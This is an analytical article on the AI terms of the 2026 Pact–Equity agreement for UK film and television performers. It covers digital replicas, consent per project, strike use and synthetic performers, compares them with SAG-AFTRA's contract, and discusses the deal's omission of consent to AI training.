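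It's also unclear whether replica work would count towards secondary payments. On films, the formula for dividing these payments gives each performer up to five points for time worked. An actor whose replica is used in her place for three days could lose points unless the agreement counts those days as time she worked.

The access rule would stop a producer from passing a scan around casually, but not from sharing it with several effects companies. Its main advantage over data protection law is that a performer could complain of a breach of contract without taking a data protection case to court or the regulator. Public accounts of the deal don't mention a date for deleting the scan or a duty to tell the performer who has it.

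### Reshoots, sequels and dubbing

Permission by project gives a performer limited control over reshoots. The director might decide, after the actor playing the motorcycle courier has gone home, that the fall needs a new angle and the courier needs an extra line. Because the film is still the same project, the permission she gave at the start may cover both changes. The producer would presumably owe her a payment, which the 2021 agreement didn't clearly require. But she might have no chance to object to the line unless the agreement requires the original permission to describe what the replica will do. The American contract protects her better here because its new definition of "scripted" excludes late additions of this kind.

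The new rule looks like a clear improvement for sequels. The 2021 films agreement lets a producer use an actor's likeness in a sequel without separate consent if she also appears in it. A sequel is a separate project in the ordinary sense of the word, so the producer would now need her consent. The producer might still own the replica, as under SAG-AFTRA's 2023 terms. The union explained in a bulletin that the employer legally owns a replica made in connection with a performer's job, but needs her consent to use it on another project and usually has to pay her again. It compared this to the rules on reusing film clips.

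How far an actor's consent extends depends on how the agreement defines "project", and neither EconoTimes nor Cedar News gives a definition. If a project is a whole television series, an actor who consents in the first year of a long-running drama may have consented for a decade. The producer would have to ask again each year if a project is a single season. The definition would determine whether consent covers trailers and spin-offs. A producer might also list three planned films in the first contract and argue that each is a specific project. That would be narrower than blanket consent, but a newcomer would still be giving permission for films that nobody has written yet.

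Dubbing is harder to judge. If software makes an actor speak German in her own voice, it uses a digital copy of that voice to produce words she never said. This fits the usual meaning of a digital replica, so the producer should need her permission. But the German version is arguably part of the same project, so her original permission may be enough. The American contract has a separate clause on dubbing, but the public accounts of the British deal don't mention dubbing.

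### Replicas made from old footage

The reported rules apply to a "digital replica" and don't specify how the producer makes it. On an ordinary reading, they would cover a no-scan replica that an effects team builds from the film's own footage. According to The Canary, Equity listed explicit protection for no-scan replicas in June among the American terms that Pact and the streamers should match, so it would be odd for Equity to recommend a deal that left them out. But the American union thought the point uncertain enough to need explicit wording in its new contract, and it isn't clear from the public accounts whether Equity obtained the same wording.

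Footage from an earlier job is a harder case. Say a producer wants to use footage from a 2015 series to create a younger digital replica of one of its actors. If the producer hires her for the new production under the new agreement, it should need her permission for the replica. If it doesn't hire her, she has no contract with this producer, and her 2015 contract follows whatever terms applied at the time. The deal would then help her only if it also covered performers the producer hadn't hired or applied to older contracts, and nothing public suggests that it does either. Otherwise, she would have to rely on data protection law and any performers' rights she had kept.

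The same problem could affect the thousands of scans that, according to Equity's members, productions had already made by 2025. The agreement would start in January 2027, so a producer who already holds a scan and a broad consent from an earlier contract might argue that the old consent still applies, at least until they hire the performer again. The public accounts of the deal don't cover this.

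### An actor who would lose the job by refusing

Nothing in the public terms prevents a producer from making a replica a condition of the job. The American contract apparently allows this too.

The rule on projects limits what the producer can demand, which is a real gain for a performer with no bargaining power. A newcomer may still have to accept a replica for the current film, but she shouldn't have to give up control over her replica in every later film to get the part.

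However, she could lose even that through a special stipulation. A studio could offer a higher fee in return for a wider consent, unless Equity and Pact have put the AI clauses on the short list of terms that nobody can change. Creamer covers the package in some detail, from make-up to sustainability, but doesn't mention special stipulations. The public doesn't know whether a producer can pay to get out of the AI terms, and that may be the most important unknown about them.

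### A strike

The agreement bars producers from using a replica during a strike "in any circumstance where consent is required for such use", Cedar News reports. The phrase most naturally covers any use that requires consent under the agreement, even if the performer has already given it. A ban that applied only to producers without consent would add nothing, because they couldn't use the replica anyway.

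The British agreement's exceptions are unknown. American producers can make some digital alterations to a recorded performance without asking the performer. If the British agreement has similar exceptions, those alterations could continue during a strike.

It's also uncertain whether the clause covers action short of a strike. If members refused scans but went on acting, a producer could build replicas of them from the day's footage. If "strike" means only a complete stoppage, the clause wouldn't prevent this, and the performers would have to rely on having refused permission at the start.

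British performers who joined an American strike would have no legal protection, as Equity warned in 2023. The American clause applies only if the performer could have refused to work. The published British phrase has no such condition, so it could protect more people, but only if "a strike" includes one by another union.

### Synthetic performers

No specific rule on synthetic performers has become public. Creamer reports that the deal includes safeguards that "prioritise human creativity in the industry", and quotes Paul W Fleming, Equity's general secretary, as saying that human performance would be "valued and prioritised". Equity reported significant progress on both replicas and synthetic performers in December 2025, so the agreement may well contain more than a general statement.

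The difference between replicas and synthetic performers matters because consent rules are little use against a generated character. Equity would need a power of its own, such as the right to be notified and object, or the right to require a payment from the producer that cancels out the saving from not hiring an actor.

SAG-AFTRA has the first kind of power, backed by arbitration. Fleming's word "prioritised" resembles the American principle of "strongly favoring human performances", which Equity had asked for by name in June. A British clause might copy the principle but leave out the procedure. A producer could then say it had considered human actors first and use a synthetic one anyway, and Equity would find it hard to prove a breach.

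### Comparison with the American contract

The reported British rules on access and strikes are very close to the American ones, and some of the wording is the same. This suggests that the negotiators worked from the American text, and makes it more likely that some of the unpublished British terms match it too. Both sides also had reason to work from the American text, because they had publicly used foreign terms as a benchmark.

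In the table, "not public" means that EconoTimes, Cedar News and Creamer report no term on the subject. The agreement may still contain one.

| Subject | Pact-Equity deal | American contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica in another project | New permission for each project | Consent and, in most cases, further payment |
| Payment for replica use | Yes, amount not public | Generally based on the days the performer would have worked in person |
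| Replica made without a scan | Not public | Same consent as for a scan, if made in connection with the performer's job |
| Dubbing by replica | Not public | Consent, for productions that start shooting from 1 July 2027 |
| Access to the replica | Only people with a legitimate business need | The same, with "commercially reasonable efforts" to prevent misuse |
| Sale to another company | Not public | Seller remains responsible, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the rules |
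| Reason for a scan | Not public | Producer must have an "articulable business reason" |
| Use during a strike | No use that requires consent | No use that requires consent, if the performer could have refused to work |
| Synthetic performers | Human performance "prioritised", no test public | Notice, bargaining and the "significant additional value" test |
| End of the agreement | 31 December 2029 | 30 June 2030 |

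The unknown term on sales matters because a company set up for a single film could sell a performer's replica and then close. Its promise to ask her permission would do little to protect her unless the buyer also had to keep it. Equity's list of American terms in June included "transfer protection", so the union knew about the problem.

The British deal would end six months before the American contract, so Equity could reopen its AI terms first but would lose the chance to copy whatever SAG-AFTRA won in 2030.

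### "First ever" and "best in the business"

C21Media's *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers* (2026) reports that Equity called the terms the "first ever collective AI protections for performers in UK film and television". Taken literally, this is wrong for television, because Equity's agreement with Welsh producers, which members approved earlier that year, already included collective AI protections for television performers. Equity had described that agreement more carefully, as one of the first of its kind.

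The claim is much fairer for films and for most British television. The Welsh agreement covers programmes for a single broadcaster, while Pact's terms apply to most UK production. Before 2026, performers had to look for AI protection mainly in their own contracts. The 2021 films agreement had only its weak likeness clause. In November 2023, Pact's *AI wording in cast contracts* (2023) told producers that the association was working with Equity on wording for special stipulations, and warned them not to concede any AI wording in the meantime. Pact has now agreed to put such terms in the collective agreement, so a newcomer doesn't need an agent to ask for them.

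Fleming's other claim, that Equity had achieved "the best AI provisions in the business", is harder to support. On access and strikes, the reported British terms roughly match the American ones. The American contract has known rules on replicas made without a scan, dubbing, sales and synthetic performers, but the British terms on these subjects aren't public. None of the published British terms is clearly stronger, except perhaps the strike clause. The British deal also has no explicit protection on AI training, as Equity told members.

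Fleming has seen the whole agreement, and the unpublished clauses may justify his confidence, but he was also asking almost 8,000 people to vote for it. On the public evidence, it would be safer to describe the agreement as close to the American standard in several respects.

### Pay and other terms

The AI terms are part of a package that would run from January 2027 to 31 December 2029. Minimum fees on films with budgets above £50 million would rise by 24.1% over the three years, including 17% in the first, EconoTimes reports. Minimum fees would rise by 13.5% on films costing between £30 million and £50 million, and by 9% in television. The initial payment would cover 10 years of television use instead of 15, so performers could start to receive secondary payments five years sooner. Casting directors would have to give at least 72 hours' notice for a self-tape, ask for no more than six pages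 and not require the actor to find someone to read the other parts, according to Creamer. The deal also requires suitable hair and make-up for artists of all ethnicities, commits producers to casting disabled artists in disabled roles, and adds principles on bullying and harassment and a "Green Rider" on environmental impact.

### The vote

The online ballot closed at noon on 30 November. By 5 December, Equity did not appear to have published the result or the turnout, so it isn't known whether members have accepted the deal.

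A yes vote seems likely. Equity recommended the deal, and most of the package consists of improvements members had asked for. SAG-AFTRA members and Equity's members in Wales both approved their agreements by large majorities earlier in the year. The main reason for doubt is AI training, which the performers who signed the 2025 open letter called a red line.

Members had to accept or reject the whole package, so a television actor who welcomed the self-tape rules and earlier secondary payments but thought the AI terms too weak could not reject those terms alone. Even a large majority would therefore be weak evidence that performers were satisfied with the AI terms. Turnout will better show how much they still care about AI, because it can be compared with the 75.1% turnout in December 2025, when the question was only about scanning and AI.

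If members have rejected the deal, the 2021 films agreement will stay in force for now. Equity will then have to decide whether to seek better terms from Pact or hold the statutory ballot it has threatened since December 2025.

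## Consent to AI training, the demand the deal leaves out

Equity told its members that the November offer does not explicitly protect their performances from being used to train AI systems, EconoTimes reports, citing the Guardian. The union had asked for informed consent. Performers would gain some control over digital copies of themselves, but apparently none over models trained on their work to generate other people.

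### How a model learns from a performance

A company trains a video model on a huge number of short clips, each with a description such as "a woman in a leather jacket gets off a motorbike". In a common method called diffusion, software adds random noise to a clip and the model estimates what the noise was. The software compares this estimate with the actual noise, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, or parameters, to make the next estimate slightly better. After millions of these corrections, the model can start from pure noise and a new description, and remove the noise in steps to produce a clip that nobody filmed.

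One actor's scene contributes a few of those corrections. They usually leave the parameters with a little information about how she moves and reacts, mixed with the same kind of information about everybody else. The model doesn't normally store the scene as a file, but models do sometimes reproduce a clip closely, especially one that appeared many times in the training data.

An older and simpler kind of face model makes the mixing easier to see. Suppose a company has scans of 200 heads. Software works out the average head and the main ways in which the others differ from it, such as the width of the jaw. It can then build a new one:

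new face = average face + (a × first difference) + (b × second difference) + …

Each actor supplied one two-hundredth of the average. With new values for a and b, the result may look like none of them.

Footage used to train a model contains acting, speech and movement through a scene, while a scan gives the exact shape of a face from every side under known lighting. A small number of scans could therefore be worth more to a developer than many hours of television.

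### Why consent to a replica doesn't settle it

A performer who agrees to a replica can picture her own face on a particular character in a particular film. The Pact deal requires separate permission for each project, which suits replicas. But AI training has no single project or role that she could approve. Other companies may use the model for years, and the replica rules never apply if none of their characters looks like her.

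Training an AI model and making a digital replica can overlap. To clone one actor's voice, a company may adjust a general model using only her recordings. This is training, but it produces a replica, so her permission for the replica would presumably cover it. That permission wouldn't naturally extend to training a general model on the same recordings, though a producer might ask for both permissions in one clause.

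American video game performers have already faced this problem in negotiations. In March 2025 SAG-AFTRA (2025) told members that employers wanted AI terms to cover only work that was "objectively identifiable" as a specific performer's. By the union's account, the employers meant a one-to-one match between a character and an actor, so blended voices or movements might not count, and "movement performance is almost always blended". This is one side's description of a proposal, not a final contract. But a rule based on recognition could fail stunt performers, whose job is often to avoid being recognised.

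### From red line to omission

The performers who signed the open letter of June 2025 called AI training a red line. In the text that Televisual printed, they said they would refuse any deal without "key protections for the use of our personal data for training AI systems". Equity itself demanded consent, but the letter's wording left some room to negotiate, because a right to notice or payment might also count as a protection.

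In December, the union complained that Pact had still not addressed this "major section" of its claim, according to The Canary's *Equity to ballot members over use of artificial intelligence in movies* (2025). Equity wanted producers, content owners and third parties to obtain informed consent before training AI on performers' data, including recorded performances and scans. It also said that Pact had not responded with "adequate contractual assurances", so it may have offered something that the union thought too weak. Training was by then the main unresolved AI demand, though the two sides hadn't agreed on royalties either.

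The text of Pact's January offer isn't public, so it isn't known whether Pact changed its position on AI training before the November deal, which has no explicit term on training.

Equity apparently acknowledged the gap to members and recommended the deal anyway, though its explanation to them is known only second-hand. In the public statement Creamer reports, Fleming praised the AI provisions without mentioning training. Equity does not appear to have said publicly why it settled without the protection.

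The most likely reason for the omission is that Equity had no precedents left to cite. In June it had demanded "the global industry standard", and the American contract at the centre of that standard doesn't require consent to training. To get more, Equity would probably have had to hold a statutory ballot and delay the pay rises and the rest of the package.

If the deal has no protection on training, it crosses the letter's red line. Equity could point to the word "explicit" and argue that other terms help indirectly, such as the rule limiting access to replicas to people with a legitimate business need. That would be a weak defence, because the rule covers replicas and not ordinary footage, and a producer might call a licence fee a business need. A better answer is that members who still regarded training as a red line could vote to reject the deal, provided they knew about the omission.

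### The case for consent and the objections

Performers argue that a company should have to get their informed consent and pay them before it trains a model on their performances. Their reasons are that training uses their work and personal data, and that the resulting model can produce substitutes for them.

Producers can answer the first premise by pointing out that they usually own the recordings. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*, written for members after the 2023 strike, accepts that employers on American films legally own everything they create from a performer's work. It describes the consent rules for replicas as "bargained exceptions to the employer's legal rights". British performers often transfer their rights in a recording too, though they keep their rights over their personal data.

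A producer's ownership of a film explains why performers need a clause on training, but it is a weak reason to refuse them one. A producer also owns the film it sells to another broadcaster, and may still have to pay the cast again. The Pact films agreement sets separate prices for use in cinemas, on television and on video on demand. Training looks like another use, and few performers could have had it in mind when they agreed a fee ten years ago. A producer who bought every possible use outright has a stronger case for refusing.

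The second premise, that a model can produce substitutes for performers, is reasonable, though the size of the threat is a guess. Tilly Norwood shows that a company can generate a character to present as an actor, but not how many acting jobs such characters will take.

It's also hard to measure what any one performer contributes. Suppose a series supplies ten hours of a million-hour training set, and an actor appears in five of them. She accounts for 0.0005% of the data. Removing her would probably make no visible difference to what the model generates, and nobody could calculate how much of a particular generated courier came from her.

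The payment side of this problem is fairly simple to solve. The films agreement already divides secondary payments by a points formula based on time and salary, regardless of whose acting sold the film. Equity and Pact could divide a training fee the same way.

The problem is worse for jobs, because if one actor refuses consent, the developer can build almost the same model without her, and that model can still replace her. Consent lets her stay out of something she objects to, but it hardly protects her living unless a great many performers refuse together. Limits on the use of synthetic performers would probably protect acting jobs better than individual consent to training.

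Even a good consent clause in a contract between Equity and Pact wouldn't stop a developer from collecting episodes from the internet without asking the producer. When SAG-AFTRA discussed a general ban on AI in 2023, it likewise told members that it couldn't control companies with which it had no bargaining relationship. Equity's petition on Megaphone UK accuses technology companies of "helping themselves" to creative workers' intellectual property and personal data, and asks the government to act.

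This objection is much stronger for broadcast episodes than for scans. A developer can't scrape a scan that has only been on an effects company's server. It has to get the file from the production or one of its suppliers, and the producer can forbid both from sharing it for training. The same applies to unused takes. Producers could therefore give most of the assurance about scans that Fleming asked for in December 2025. A ban limited to training on scans might have been a sensible compromise, but neither side is publicly known to have proposed one.

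Individual consent would also be awkward to administer. If a series has a cast of 40 and each actor is 95% likely to agree, the chance that all 40 agree is only about 13%. If anyone refused, the producer would have to cut their scenes from the training material, which could make the remaining footage useless for training if they had large parts. Performers may reply that a right to refuse is supposed to have this effect. Equity could make consent easier to administer by negotiating whole-cast licences that individuals could opt out of, but an opt-out gives an actor less control than a rule requiring her consent first.

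### Pact's reasons

Pact defended its position to Screen Daily in December 2025, saying that its terms matched foreign safeguards that were already proven and that the future was too uncertain for the protections Equity wanted.

Pact was right that the main foreign precedent, the American contract of 2023, didn't require consent to training. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) noted that nothing in the contract prohibited the use of performances to train AI tools. But because the contract had no safeguard against training, it couldn't have proved that its safeguards protected actors from it.

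The point about uncertainty is stronger, because a broad clause could cover harmless tools, such as software that learns from a film's own footage how to remove a safety wire. The two sides could have dealt with this by defining which kinds of training need consent, or by agreeing to review the clause after a year.

Waiting is also risky for performers, because training is difficult to undo. A developer can delete an actor's footage after training, but the model's parameters will still reflect it, and the only sure way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without it. If producers license footage for training while Equity and Pact are still negotiating, any later protection may come too late for the performers in it.

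Some producers may also want to keep training licences as a possible source of income while commissions are scarce. Pact hasn't given this as a reason, so it is speculation.

### What other performers' agreements require

SAG-AFTRA said in 2023 that a ban on training was "not something that we could achieve" in that round of bargaining. None of the Hollywood guilds obtained one. The directors' agreement didn't mention training, while the writers reserved the right to argue that training on their material breached their agreement or the law. SAG-AFTRA said it had kept the same right, though its contract didn't mention that right. It also said it could return to the issue if the courts and the US Copyright Office found that training required consent.

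The American contract of 2026 goes a little further. In the summary by the Association of Talent Agents, a producer must notify the union in writing if it grants a licence to train AI on performances, but only if all of these conditions apply:

- The licence goes to a company outside the producer's own corporate group.
- The producer receives compensation for it.
- The performances are in footage or soundtrack made under the union's film and television contracts.
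- The AI system is generative, commercially available and open to the public.

The union can then ask for a meeting about the licence, including "remuneration, if any", and may have to keep what it learns confidential. It cannot stop the licence, and the producer doesn't have to notify the performers. A studio that trained its own model for its own productions would apparently not have to notify the union under this clause, although such a model could take acting work as easily as a public one.

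Still, notice is useful because a union that knows which studios are selling footage, and for how much, can ask for a share in the next round of bargaining. Without notice, the union may not know that studios are earning this money.

American writers and directors obtained similar terms in 2026. According to Jackson Lewis, the writers' union gets written notice when a company licenses scripts to train a public, commercial AI system, and can discuss the licence and compensation. The directors' agreement requires transparency about licences to train commercial systems. All three unions ended up with notice or transparency, which suggests that the studios were firm in refusing to require consent.

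The American contracts for commercials, which SAG-AFTRA members approved in 2025, are harder to compare. The union announced "detailed informed consent and compensation guardrails for the use of A.I.", but it is unclear from this description whether "use" includes training.

Equity's Welsh agreement may be the nearest thing to a British precedent. It requires consent for digital reuse, which arguably includes copying a performance into a training set. But a TAC producer could reply that the rule covers only new appearances by the performer.

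### A television series licensed to an AI company

Suppose a British company makes a six-part drama in 2027 under the new agreement, and the actor from the earlier examples plays the motorcycle courier. After the broadcast, the company licenses the six finished hours and 150 hours of unused footage to an AI developer for £100,000. The developer wants to train a general video model and doesn't plan to copy anyone in the cast.

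Whoever owns the rights in the footage has to agree to license it for AI training. This might be the production company, the broadcaster or a streamer that paid for the series. On the publicly known terms, the deal doesn't require consent from the actor, her stunt double or the rest of the cast. It doesn't cover extras. The producer has no known duty to tell Equity about the licence. Data protection law still applies, but it may not require the actor's consent.

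It's also unclear whether the cast would be paid. A developer that buys training data doesn't show the series to anybody, so the rules on secondary payments may not apply. If the cast received 3.5% of the licence fee, the share that casts of larger films get from UK channels after the initial period, 40 actors would divide £3,500, an average of £87.50 each. That is little compensation for helping to build a possible competitor.

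The access rule might help the actor if the producer also sent the developer a usable replica of her, because the producer would have to show a legitimate business need. The rule is less certain to cover a raw scan, because a scan isn't a replica until somebody builds one from it, and the agreement's definition of a replica isn't public.

A year later, another British producer uses the model to generate a courier for a film. If audiences can recognise the actor, the character is in effect a digital replica, and she can object that nobody asked her permission. She may, however, have no contract with this second producer. If the courier doesn't look like anyone recognisable, the replica rules don't require her consent, even if the model learned from her how a courier gets off a motorbike.

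Under the American contract, the producer wouldn't have needed her consent for the training licence either. But because the producer was paid for the licence, SAG-AFTRA would have received notice of it and could have asked for a meeting about money. The union would have had no right to notice if the developer had belonged to the same group as the studio.

With enough bargaining power, the actor could have protected herself better by negotiating a ban on training in her own contract in 2027. The producer would then have had to get her agreement or leave her scenes out of the licence.
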